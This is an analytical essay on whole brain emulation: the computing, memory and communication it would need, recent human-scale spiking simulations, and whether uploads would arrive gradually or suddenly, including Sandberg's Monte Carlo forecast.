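| 6. Metabolome | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 1 EB |
| 7. Proteome | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10 EB |
| 8. Protein complexes | 10²⁰ states | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ | 100 EB |
| 9. Positions of complexes | 10²¹ states | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | 1 ZB |
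| 10. Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 310,000 ZB |

For level 4, multiplying 10¹⁵ connections by 10 operations per step and 1,000 steps per second gives 10¹⁹ FLOPS, ten times the roadmap's total. The roadmap's 10¹⁸ is correct for 10¹⁴ connections, the low end of current estimates of the number of synapses, so either figure is defensible. Synapses account for nearly all the computing, since updating the 10¹¹ neurons themselves with the same number of operations per step would take only 10¹⁵ FLOPS.

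From level 6 down, the estimates assume that the computer updates slow chemistry as often as it updates voltages. Sandberg and Bostrom also note that gene expression takes minutes to hours, so a model could update it much less often. If a computer updated the 10¹⁹ concentrations of level 7 ten times a second, the requirement would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²³ FLOPS. But a study of heat limits that they cite expected the biggest machines built with conventional technology to reach only 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOPS.

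At level 10, molecules move so fast that the model needs 10¹⁵ steps for each second of activity, so it can't use longer steps. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations that track individual atoms typically cover less than a millionth of a second of activity, or a few millionths on the most powerful hardware. They consider it unrealistic at present to emulate even one neuron this way.

Simulating the body and surroundings adds very little computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about 10¹⁴ FLOPS for a body with 600 muscles and several times that for an environment convincing to all the senses.

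### How firm is the compartment estimate?

The roadmap's entry for a compartment at level 5 is "10³ FLOPS per ms per compartment". To get 10²², one has to treat this as 1,000 operations per step, with 10,000 steps a second:

10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²²

If the entry means what it says, each compartment needs 1,000 operations per millisecond, and there are 1,000 milliseconds in a second:

10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10³ = 10²¹

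The lower figure matches Eugene Izhikevich's count of 1,200 operations per millisecond for the basic Hodgkin-Huxley equations, or 120 per 0.1-millisecond step. The higher figure is about eight times as many operations per step, which might be enough for a compartment with a dozen types of ion channel instead of the basic model's two types and a leak current.

An appendix to the roadmap gives a third figure, 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, for the same 10¹⁵ compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied by 1,200 without converting milliseconds to seconds, so the figure should be 1.2 × 10²¹. The memory figure beside it, 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, is also wrong. At 14 bytes per compartment, the model needs 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, so it looks as if someone multiplied by the number of neurons twice. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the 10²⁸ figure as the top of the range of storage estimates.

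The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku allows a rough check. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it ran at an estimated 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS. Each second of activity took up to 32 seconds to compute, so it required about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 2.6 × 10¹⁰ for each of the 9 million neurons. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPS, which is closer to the lower reading. But the simulated cells had hundreds of compartments each, far fewer than the 10,000 assumed in the roadmap. On the other hand, most neurons in a human brain are small cells in the cerebellum, which would need fewer compartments than a cortical cell.

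Simulating dendrites that behave in complicated ways doesn't necessarily require 10²² FLOPS, because a simpler model might reproduce their behavior with much less computation. The ELM neuron, for example, approximates a detailed model of a rat cortical neuron using about 8,000 adjustable parameters. If a computer multiplies and adds once per parameter every millisecond, each neuron requires 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOPS and 86 billion of them require 1.4 × 10¹⁸. Cells with more synapses would need more, and nobody has shown that a network of these approximations behaves like a brain.

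### The 2025 estimate

Zanichelli and colleagues work out the computing requirements of two brain models. The simpler one has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The other has neurons with five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, and synapses that temporarily strengthen or weaken with use. Neither model can form lasting memories. According to the summary on their website, a human-scale model needs about 10¹⁹ FLOPS and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, and a mouse-scale model needs about a thousandth of that.

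For the five-compartment model, they allow 345 operations per neuron and 8 per synapse at each step of 0.1 milliseconds:

Neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 345 × 10⁴ = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS

Synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴ = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS

Synapses account for 98% of the newer estimate, which is about 700 times smaller than the roadmap's estimate for level 5. The roadmap assumes roughly one compartment per synapse and 1,000 operations per compartment at each step, while the newer estimate assumes about a sixth as many synapses and 8 operations per synapse at each step. Zanichelli and colleagues say five compartments probably capture the computation in dendrites, but a faithful model might need hundreds.

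Real programs need more capacity than a count of operations suggests. In 2006, a simulation on an IBM supercomputer modeled 22 million neurons, each with six compartments and 500 synapses. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the machine had a nominal speed of 1.15 × 10¹³ FLOPS and took 5,942 seconds to compute one second of activity. To run in real time, it would have needed about 3 × 10⁹ FLOPS per neuron. Simulating a human brain at that rate would take 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPS, about 20 times the 2025 estimate, even though human neurons have several times as many synapses as the simulated ones.

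### Memory and communication

Graphics processors, or GPUs, do most of the world's AI computing. One widely used GPU, Nvidia's H100, performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ ordinary 32-bit operations a second. It has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, which it can read at about 3 terabytes a second. To run in real time, the five-compartment model would need the following number of H100s.

| Task | Requirement | H100s needed |
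|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS | 210,000 |
| Storing every synapse, at 16 bytes each | 2.7 PB | 34,000 |
| Reading every synapse at every step | 27 EB per second | 9 million |

The last row is by far the largest. A machine with enough chips to read the synapses in time would use only about 2% of its arithmetic capacity.

Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that Colossus, a computing cluster that the AI company xAI built with 100,000 H100 chips, could handle a human-scale model. They give its theoretical speed as 10²⁰ FLOPS, but the chips reach that speed only when they multiply large blocks of numbers at low precision, as AI models do. Updating scattered synapses doesn't involve such large blocks. At the ordinary 32-bit rate, the chips provide 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, about half of what the arithmetic requires.

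The gap between processing speed and memory has been growing for decades. Processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, this makes processors about 240 times faster, memory 10 times and links 5 times. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer that is about 42,400 times faster but has only 540 times as much memory.

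Communication is difficult because a spike is a tiny message with many destinations. In Feng and colleagues' human-scale simulation, the average message was 357 bytes, and each process had to send messages to about 19,000 others. Network links work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes, so messages this small would use about 4% of the available capacity. The program therefore bundles messages going the same way. It can hold some back because spikes in the model, like those in a brain, take time to arrive, about 76 steps on average. Bundling made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than with the standard method.

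Network delays also limit how much faster than a living brain an emulation could run. On the supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used, a message takes about a millionth of a second to travel one hop. A program that waited for messages at every 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time could run at most about 90 times faster than real time, however fast its processors were.

### Updating synapses only when spikes arrive

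Most of the reading in the table above is unnecessary. If neurons fire once a second on average, a typical synapse receives one spike in every 10,000 steps. In between, its state only fades, and a formula gives the result directly:

x(t) = x(0) · e^(−t/τ)

An event-driven program updates the synapse only when a spike arrives. It calculates at once how much the synapse has faded since the last update, then applies the effect of the spike. This takes about 100 operations per spike, whereas updating the synapse at every time step takes 80,000 operations per second.

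Event-driven updating reduces the computation for synapses in the five-compartment model from 1.4 × 10¹⁹ to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS. The neurons still need 3.0 × 10¹⁷ because their ion channels change continuously, so the total is 3.2 × 10¹⁷. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the reduction for this model as several orders of magnitude, but these figures give about 44-fold, and it can't exceed 47-fold while the program updates every neuron at every step. The reduction is larger for integrate-and-fire neurons. With the roadmap's figures for level 4, event-driven updating would reduce the requirement to about 10¹⁶ FLOPS.

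About 4,700 H100s could now do the arithmetic, but storing the synapses still takes 34,000. Renting that many at $2 per chip per hour costs $68,000 for each hour the emulation runs. A model that learns needs perhaps twice as much memory, because the computer must also store each synapse's recent activity. Lowering the numerical precision doesn't reduce memory proportionally, because the computer still has to store which neuron each synapse connects to.

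Reading from memory could remain nearly as big a problem as storage. If each spike makes the chip read or write 64 bytes for each synapse it reaches, the whole brain needs about 11 petabytes a second. In theory, 3,600 H100s could supply this, but the synapses are scattered through memory, and chips may reach only 10 to 30% of their full speed on such data. At 10%, the emulation would need 36,000 chips. If neurons fired three times a second rather than once, it would need three times as many, and reading would again be the main limit.

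Deleting the weakest half of the synapses would halve the storage and might barely affect the network's general activity. But it would be risky for an upload, because nobody knows how much of a person's memory is in weak synapses.

In theory, El Capitan could already run the five-compartment model in real time without long-term learning, since it has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and a speed of 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS. In practice, it would probably be much slower. Feng and colleagues reached about 1% of their machine's theoretical speed, and at that rate El Capitan would take about 20 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

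### Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain

Several teams have now run spiking networks on a human scale.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Time to compute one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 10¹⁵ | 27 processors | 50 days |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 4.8 × 10¹³ | 14,012 GPUs | About 2 minutes |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 10¹⁴ | 18,432 computers, each with two processors | Not reported |

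Feng and colleagues ran their program, CerebroSim, on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The main part of a run took about 50 minutes, but the team does not state how much brain activity this covered, so how much slower than real time it ran is unknown. The program averaged 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS. The smallest part of LineShine that could hold the model was 4,608 computers, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory. This is within the 1 to 3 petabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues estimated.

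The team had no connectome, so it divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks and used brain scans of living people to decide how many neurons each block should have and how strongly the blocks should connect. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units. The program sets the strength and delay of each synapse at random, and the synapses never change, because the team thought there was too little evidence to set learning rules for a whole brain. The team plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from the part of the cortex that handles touch, in a healthy and an epileptic version of the model. The healthy version fired more steadily. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that spiking simulations still don't match the signals in human brain scans well.

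One way CerebroSim saves memory wouldn't work for an upload. The simulated synapses are random, so the program can regenerate them from a formula whenever a neuron fires instead of storing them. In a smaller test, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of what it had been. Izhikevich used the same method in 2005, and Sandberg and Bostrom noted that it made the model unsuitable for emulation. An upload's computer would have to store every synapse, because no formula can regenerate the synapses a particular person acquired through experience.

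Futurism's *Computer Brain* describes another team working at a similar scale, led by Markus Diesmann at the Jülich research centre in Germany. The team has shown that a spiking network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons, could run on the supercomputer JUPITER, and it plans to combine models of smaller regions into a full simulation. Senk (2026) reviews a small network model that became a standard test for brain-simulation hardware, and reports that machines running it reached and then passed real-time speed within a few years while using much less energy.

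These results are strong evidence that computers can handle the number of neurons and synapses at level 4. But none of the models copies a real brain's wiring, so the results are no evidence that level 4 is enough detail to emulate a brain.

### Computing power for the brain's abilities

Estimates of the human brain's computing power are often for matching the brain's abilities rather than emulating it. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joe Carlsmith's central estimate is that a computer with the right software would need 10¹⁵ FLOPS to do what a brain can do. That is about 1/14,000 of what the five-compartment model needs without event-driven updating.

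Hans Moravec's older estimate, which Sandberg and Bostrom list in their appendix, ignores the brain's parts. Moravec counted the computer instructions needed to process images about as well as the retina does, scaled that up to the size of the brain, and arrived at 10¹⁴ instructions a second. His method treats a program that detects edges efficiently as a full replacement for the neurons that do the same job.

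An emulation can't take this kind of shortcut unless the replacement also preserves whatever the neurons would have learned and remembered. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second when multiplying large blocks of numbers, so a single chip already reaches the speed Carlsmith estimated. That is some evidence about when AI systems will match people at particular tasks, but very little about when anyone could run an upload.

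### How the 2008 hardware forecasts turned out

Sandberg and Bostrom also used two trends to estimate when $1 million would buy enough processing power for each level. Supercomputers had been getting ten times more powerful every 3.7 years, and Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that processing power per dollar would grow at the same rate. Ordinary computers were improving more slowly, by a factor of ten every 6.4 years.

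| Level | FLOPS | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

The supercomputer dates are mistakenly based on a budget of $100 million instead of $1 million. They start from Roadrunner, which reached 10¹⁵ FLOPS in 2008 and cost about $100 million. By the roadmap's own price formula, $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOPS in 2026, and the other dates in that column would also be about seven years later.

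Even the corrected forecast was much too optimistic. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a top supercomputer. If El Capitan cost that much, 10¹⁸ FLOPS cost about $345 million. Reaching 10¹⁸ FLOPS in ordinary arithmetic with GPUs takes about 15,000 H100s, which would cost $450 million at a typical price of $30,000 each. The faster trend implied a price of little more than $1 million by now. The slower trend implied about $440 million in 2007 dollars, so real prices have fallen slightly faster than that.

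AI has pushed hardware closer to the optimistic trend for one kind of work, low-precision matrix multiplication. At this precision, 1,000 H100s reach 10¹⁸ FLOPS for about $30 million. An emulation could benefit if its builders replaced compartments with artificial neural networks like the ELM neuron, which can use this arithmetic.

At $345 million per 10¹⁸ FLOPS, the roadmap's estimate of 10²² FLOPS for a compartment model would cost about $3.5 trillion, and the lower reading of 10²¹ about $345 billion. The five-compartment model would cost $4.8 billion if the computer updated every synapse at every step. With event-driven updating, the arithmetic would cost only $110 million, but storing the synapses would take 34,000 H100s, bringing the total to about $1 billion. The $3.5 trillion estimate is about 3,500 times that total. In the 16 years from 2008 to El Capitan, the price of a given amount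 of supercomputing fell by a factor of about 300, so choosing the right model could reduce the price more than that hardware progress did.

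## Why the last technology to mature decides between gradual and sudden arrival

An upload requires a detailed enough scan, a way of turning the scan into a working model, and a computer that can run the model. If these become available at times T_scan, T_interpretation and T_computing, the earliest possible date for an upload is

T = max(T_scan, T_interpretation, T_computing)

Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) uses this rule to generate possible timelines. Sandberg and Bostrom had already argued in their 2008 roadmap that the last technology to mature also affects how suddenly uploads arrive.

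### The argument step by step

1. An upload requires all three capabilities.
2. They develop fairly independently, so they are unlikely to become good enough at the same time.
3. The capabilities that are ready early keep improving while the last one lags behind.
4. Some capabilities are much harder to achieve for a large brain than for a small one, while others are about equally hard for both.
5. If the last capability gets harder with brain size, researchers will emulate larger and larger animals before they reach humans. If it doesn't, success with a simple animal can lead quickly to success with humans.

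Sandberg and Bostrom leave the fourth step implicit, but the conclusion depends on it. A microscope that can follow the thinnest axons in a mouse can follow them in a human. A rule that predicts a cell's behaviour from its appearance works for every cell of that type, however many there are. The computing power and scanning time required, however, grow with the amount of tissue. Scanning therefore has to be split into resolution and throughput, which is the volume of tissue that microscopes can image in a year.

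| Last to arrive | What people see before the first upload | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Emulations of larger and larger animals | The price of computers and the size of the budget |
| Scanning throughput | Emulations of small animals, and a huge expansion of scanning facilities | Money |
| Scanning resolution | Possibly very little | Invention of a better scanning method |
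| Interpretation or neuron models | Possibly very little, after years of failed attempts | Scientific discovery |

In the last two cases, Sandberg and Bostrom think a fairly small project could go from emulating simple organisms to emulating complex ones before society had much time to consider human uploads. Sandberg adds that people might have stopped paying attention by then, because the field had seemed stuck for so long.

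Throughput is different because money can buy it. About 30,000 electron microscopes might take ten years to scan a human brain. The same microscopes could scan a mouse brain in a day or two, and ten times as many could scan a human brain in a year. The date of the first upload would then depend on when someone chose to pay for the microscopes and whether governments allowed the project, which would be hard to hide at that size.

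The second step assumes that computing, microscopy and interpretation advance independently, which is only partly true. Games and business drive progress in computing, while research grants pay for most microscopy and few people work on interpretation. But Sandberg and Bostrom also point out that better microscopes make image processing more useful, and that slow progress in one area can reduce funding for another.

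Even if the three capabilities mature independently, the last may not come long after the second. Suppose each is equally likely to mature at any time in a 50-year period. The gap between the second and the last then averages 12.5 years, and the chance that it exceeds g years is (1 − g/50)³, which is 73% for 5 years and 22% for 20. If progress in one area speeds up the others, the gap will usually be shorter.

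### From mouse to human

If computing is the last technology to mature, the warning time depends on how fast computers improve. When computing power per dollar grows tenfold every D years, emulating an animal with a fraction s of the human number of synapses becomes affordable D · log₁₀(1/s) years before emulating a human does. D is 3.7 or 6.4 years under the roadmap's two trends.

| Animal | Synapses, as a share of the human number | Years before human emulation, D = 3.7 | Years before human emulation, D = 6.4 |
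|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque | 14% | 3 | 5 |
| Cat | 3% | 6 | 10 |
| Rat | 0.26% | 10 | 17 |
| Mouse | 0.1% | 11 | 19 |
| Fruit fly | 0.000005% | 27 | 47 |

The fly figure compares the 50 million synapses in Shiu and colleagues' model with the 10¹⁵ in a human brain. The price of supercomputing fell about 300-fold in the 16 years to El Capitan, or tenfold every 6.5 years, so the longer intervals fit recent experience better.

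These intervals assume that the animal and human projects have the same budget. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that spending $1 billion instead of $1 million would bring an emulation forward by 11 to 19 years, the same as the gap between mouse and human. If someone emulated a mouse on a $1 million computer and a government then offered $1 billion for a human emulation, the gap in computing would disappear. It would remain only if the mouse project had already spent about as much as anyone was willing to.

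Builders could also accept a slow emulation. A human emulation running at a thousandth of normal speed needs about as much processing power as a mouse emulation running at full speed, although it still needs a human-sized memory. It would take 2.7 years to live through one day. It could still show that human emulation works, long before uploads run fast enough to do a job.

When computing is the last technology to mature, uploads therefore continue to arrive gradually after the first one. If the first upload needs a $1 billion computer, the price takes another 11 to 19 years to fall to $1 million, which is roughly the price at which Sandberg thinks emulations start to compete with human workers.

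### Hardware overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term for AI as a situation in which a lot of computing hardware is available to run powerful systems as soon as the software exists. For emulation, it means having more computing power than one emulation needs when emulation first works. If the hardware for one emulation was affordable t years earlier, the same budget now buys

N = 10^(t/D)

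copies. After 20 years, N is about 1,300 if D is 6.4 and about 250,000 if D is 3.7. The owners could run fewer copies faster instead. At about 90 times normal speed, where network delays might set the limit, the power for 1,300 ordinary copies could run about 15.

The world has no such overhang yet. Even with the five-compartment model, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could run fewer than three uploads. If someone solved scanning and interpretation tomorrow, and this model proved detailed enough, the price of running one upload would still take 12 to 20 years on these trends to fall from $68,000 an hour to $50.

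*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines the same issue for AI, and Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) explains the reasoning. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will run near the limit of what its developers can afford, and growth in hardware will limit how fast its impact spreads. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving during the wait, and developers will be able to run many copies immediately. An early arrival should therefore be fairly gradual and a late one abrupt. Sandberg finds it hard to make a coherent case for a late but smooth arrival. He notes that surplus computing power, or overhang, would also build up before brain emulation if neuroscience were what delayed it.

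A late but gradual arrival is easier to defend for emulation. Shulman and Sandberg start from forecasts that hardware matching the brain's power will be cheap within a few decades. But an emulation might need far more power than that if it has to reproduce the brain in very fine detail. Computing could then be the last technology to mature, and it could mature late.

### How the level of detail affects suddenness

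Suppose scanning and interpretation both reach human scale in 30 years, whatever the level of detail, and computing power keeps getting ten times cheaper every 6.4 years. The table starts from the prices in the previous section.

| Model of a human brain | Cost of the computer now | Cost in 30 years | Copies that $1 billion would then buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five compartments per neuron, with event-driven synapses | $1 billion | $20,000 | 49,000 |
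| Detailed compartments, 10²² FLOPS | $3.5 trillion | $71 million | 14 |
| Metabolome, 10²⁵ FLOPS | $3.5 quadrillion | $71 billion | None |

Everything else being equal, uploads would arrive more suddenly if emulation needs less detail. If the coarsest model is enough, a whole workforce could appear at once. If emulation needs detailed compartments, the same breakthrough would produce a handful of very expensive uploads. If it needs the metabolome level, a mouse emulation would cost $71 million, so builders with $1 billion could emulate mice immediately but would have to wait about 12 years to emulate humans.

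The level of detail also changes how hard the other two capabilities are to achieve. Coarser models require more understanding, so interpretation or neuron models are more likely to mature last, which strengthens the link between a coarse level and a sudden arrival.

The link between a fine level of detail and a gradual arrival is weaker. A metabolome model requires the concentrations of small molecules, which today's electron microscopes barely reveal. If nobody invented a suitable scanner for 80 years, computing might by then be cheap enough even for this model, and uploads could arrive suddenly once the scanner was invented. A fine level leads to a gradual arrival only if scanning improves faster than computing gets cheaper.

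A gradual path could also turn sudden halfway. Once the first builders had a working emulation, they could remove details one at a time and see whether its behaviour changed. If the five-compartment model turned out to be enough, the cost would fall about 3,500-fold, as much as it would in 23 years of hardware progress, and uploads that had been rare and expensive would suddenly be cheap.

Missing data, not computing power, holds back emulation of the worm *C. elegans*, even at a fine level of detail. Scaling the roadmap's metabolome estimate by the number of neurons gives about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS for the worm, which is well within the power of El Capitan. Computing could still be the last technology to mature for humans, because even if researchers solved the other problems in worms and flies, emulating a human brain at a fine enough level could require better computers.

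### How the two paths differ for society

Sandberg measures "overshoot", the number of human emulations that $1 million can run when emulation first works. If computing matures last, his model gives an overshoot between 0.001 and 1, because the builders can only just afford one emulation and he assumes they have budgets of $1 million to $1 billion. The first uploads would then be scientific demonstrations, too expensive to replace workers. If scanning or neuroscience matures last, overshoot can be very large, especially if the brain turns out to be simple and computers are far ahead.

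*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes how a large overshoot could lower wages. An uploaded contract lawyer might be willing to be copied as long as each copy could earn enough to find life worth living and repay the loan for its computer. Unless someone stopped her, she could keep making copies until contract lawyers' wages fell to that level. Even a few uploads willing to copy themselves this way would be enough to displace most lawyers. Fourteen copies would barely affect the profession, but 49,000 could affect it substantially.

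Hanson expects uploads to take some time to replace human workers. New workers learn much of a job from their colleagues, and early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. Futurism's *New Insights On When Humanity Will Reach Singularity* reports that he predicts a transition of about five years, after which people would retire because emulations did everything better. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson suggests that the world economy might then double every few weeks.

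Fast uploads could also increase an existing lead. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, imagines a project four years ahead of its rivals whose uploads run a thousand times faster than people. The project would gain 4,000 years of thinking time before its rivals caught up. At 90 times normal speed, it would still gain 360 years. Salamon hopes the leaders would use this time to make AI safe, but they could also use it to seize power. On a computing-limited path, the first uploads might run slower than people, in which case the leaders would gain no extra thinking time.

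The number of people scanned matters as well as the number of copies. If creating an upload is very expensive and copying one is cheap, Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill nearly every kind of job. Their experience would give them an advantage over anyone uploaded later. The first human connectome might cost about $100 billion, or $100,000 per copy if a million copies are made, so a company would have a strong reason to keep copying the same person. Sandberg also expects uploads to be copied from only a few people if scanning is the last technology to mature.

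A sudden arrival could be less concentrated than this. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) suggest that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them might be safer, because the first population of emulations would be larger. If builders had thousands of people's scans in storage when they learned to interpret them, they could produce thousands of different uploads at once. Eckersley and Sandberg consider this prediction weaker than their main one, which is that emulation is safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual.

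Hanson reaches a similar view on timing and opposes delaying uploads. Computers would keep getting cheaper during a ban, so under the roadmap's two trends, a ten-year delay would result in 37 to 500 times as many initial copies. A ban in one country might also move the work to another. Hanson would rather let uploads live and work among ordinary people, and tax the uploads if necessary to compensate those who lose their wages.

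But legislators need time to design such a tax. They would also have to decide whether every copy of a criminal is guilty and how many votes a thousand copies of one person get. On the gradual path, they could work on these questions while researchers emulated mice and monkeys, and revise their answers while uploads were still too expensive to be common. On the sudden path, many uploads might exist before any court had heard a case about one. Delay is therefore most useful when computing is the obstacle, because it adds time for preparation without building up an overhang, and riskier when computers are already powerful enough.

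Computer security could matter whether uploads arrive gradually or suddenly. Eckersley and Sandberg expect emulation to be more destabilising if attackers can easily steal computing time. A large hardware overhang would add to the instability, since a thief could run many uploads on stolen hardware.

### Would animal emulations always give warning?

Researchers would almost certainly try animals before humans. Sandberg and Bostrom's milestones go from invertebrates to small mammals, then large mammals, then people. That order could give society years of warning, whichever technology matures last.

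In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom holds that the order in which scanning, hardware and modelling mature affects how much warning there is, according to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014). This is right, but the order alone doesn't settle how long the warning lasts. If interpretation comes last and someone has already scanned and stored a human brain, the delay after a successful mouse emulation might be only as long as it takes to adapt the neuron models to human cells. If nobody has, builders must scan one first, which would take ten years even with 30,000 microscopes. A sudden arrival therefore requires both a late breakthrough in interpretation and either stored scans or plenty of scanning capacity. Neither the scans nor the capacity exists today, so a breakthrough in interpretation this year would still leave years of warning.

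People also have to recognise the warning. After enough exaggerated claims like those about uploaded flies in 2026, the public might ignore a real mouse emulation. A clear test, such as whether the emulated mouse remembers a maze the original mouse learned, would make that mistake less likely.

### Would investment make the technologies mature together?

Once emulation looked profitable, investors could fund scanning, interpretation and computing together. If all three matured at the same time, there would be little overhang.

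Sandberg and Bostrom expect money to expand scanning facilities and computing fairly easily, but to do less for neuroscience. Heavy investment would therefore tend to remove the obstacles that grow with brain size and leave the scientific ones until last, which makes a sudden arrival more likely. If the money came only after the scientific problems were solved, it would pay for scaling up small demonstrations and could shorten the interval between mouse and human emulations to a few years.

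Funding neuroscience early would have the opposite effect, because interpretation would mature while computers were still expensive. This fits Eckersley and Sandberg's preference for early emulation. Computing would keep improving anyway because the AI industry pays for it, so the size of the overhang depends mostly on how quickly scanning and neuroscience catch up.

### Would the first emulations be too flawed to matter?

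Hanson expects most "proto-uploads" to go crazy or attempt suicide, because their models would get important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotions. Bostrom also allows for low-fidelity emulations that can do some human tasks but are alien in other ways. If builders needed many years to turn these into reliable workers, uploads would arrive gradually even with a huge overhang.

Grace thinks emulation could still cause an unusually abrupt jump, because it copies a design that already exists. As an analogy, she imagines that an advanced civilisation has locked up its nanotechnology nearby. People could improve their lock-picking tools for years without getting any of it, then gain it all at once. Paul Christiano replies that learning principles from the brain and copying it in detail lie on a continuum. Partial understanding could make emulations cheaper or improve other AI before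 anyone had a complete human emulation. He still thinks emulation is particularly likely to produce a big jump.

Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on how much a flawed emulation can do. A model of the visual system might be useful by itself, which supports Christiano's point. But an upload that becomes psychotic after an hour is useless to most employers. Fixing the fault might let it do nearly everything the original person could, and the builders could apply the same fix to every copy.

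Overhang would also speed up the repairs. A learning fault that takes 100 days to appear would show up in about 27 hours in an emulation running at 90 times normal speed, and builders with spare computers could test hundreds of corrections in parallel. On a computing-limited path, each test would take at least 100 days, and builders might be able to run only one at a time.

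## Forecasts of when emulation arrives and how abruptly

Any forecast of when uploads will arrive has to combine guesses about the level of detail needed, the price of computers and the pace of neuroscience. Sandberg's 2014 Monte Carlo model makes these guesses explicit. It estimates the odds of different outcomes by running the same calculation 100,000 times with random inputs.

### How the model works

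Each run has six steps:

1. Draw a level of detail from a bell curve centred near level 5, electrophysiology, with a standard deviation of one level. This sets the computing power that one emulation needs.
2. Draw a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Draw a trend in computing power per dollar, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of past prices. Computing is ready when the budget buys enough of it, which on some curves never happens.
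4. Draw a year between 2014 and 2044 in which serious research on brain-scale scanning and interpretation begins.
5. Add a delay for scanning, typically about ten years, and a much less certain delay for neuroscience, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. Take the latest of the three dates.

Suppose a run draws level 5, a budget of $30 million and a price trend that makes the computer affordable in 2060. Research starts in 2030, scanning works by 2042, and neuroscientists can interpret the scans by 2070. The first emulation arrives in 2070 because neuroscience is the last technology to mature. If computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, the computer costs $300,000 by then.

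Among the runs in which emulation arrives, the median date is 2064, and the middle half fall between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% come before 2040. In 20% of all runs, computers never become good enough. Including those runs moves the median to the early 2070s.

Computing matured last in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. These results use computer prices that Koh and Magee published in 2006. When Sandberg instead used an older dataset by the economist William Nordhaus, neuroscience matured last in 51% of successful runs, computing in 32% and scanning in 17%. The median date hardly changed, at 2059.

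The reversal is smaller than it looks because the percentages exclude failed runs. With Nordhaus's prices, 51% of runs fail for lack of computing power. The table includes the failed runs.

| Outcome | Koh and Magee, successful runs | Koh and Magee, all runs | Nordhaus, successful runs | Nordhaus, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing matures last | 56% | 45% | 32% | 16% |
| Neuroscience matures last | 35% | 28% | 51% | 25% |
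| Scanning matures last | 8% | 6% | 17% | 8% |
| Computing never good enough | | 20% | | 51% |

Computing is the main obstacle in about two-thirds of all runs with either dataset. Under Nordhaus's prices, most of the runs that need a lot of computing power drop out, and in the remaining runs neuroscience is more likely to be the last requirement met.

The shape of the price curve matters more. When Sandberg replaced the S-shaped curves with exponential ones, the median moved 51 years later, to 2115, with the middle half of dates between 2101 and 2129. Although an exponential never levels off, it gives later dates because it follows the slow growth of the whole historical record instead of the faster growth after 2000. With exponential curves, computing was usually the last technology to mature. The shift in the median is nearly twice the width of the original middle half, so the model's spread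 of dates understates how uncertain the forecast is.

### Overshoot and its long tail

In the example above, the overshoot, or number of emulations that $1 million can run on arrival, is about three. The most tightly clustered half of the runs have an overshoot below 1,000, but the top quarter reach several billion, and the top tenth reach 10¹⁶, which is more than a million emulations for every person alive. Sandberg is unsure how much weight the most extreme runs deserve.

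Part of the tail is physically impossible. In the most optimistic 5% of price curves, a dollar buys at least 3 × 10⁵² instructions per second by 2100. Sandberg cites an estimate that a computer using single atoms as bits could perform up to 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram. At that limit, a dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of computer. The model also ignores the cost of electricity, although some runs would need more electricity than the world produces.

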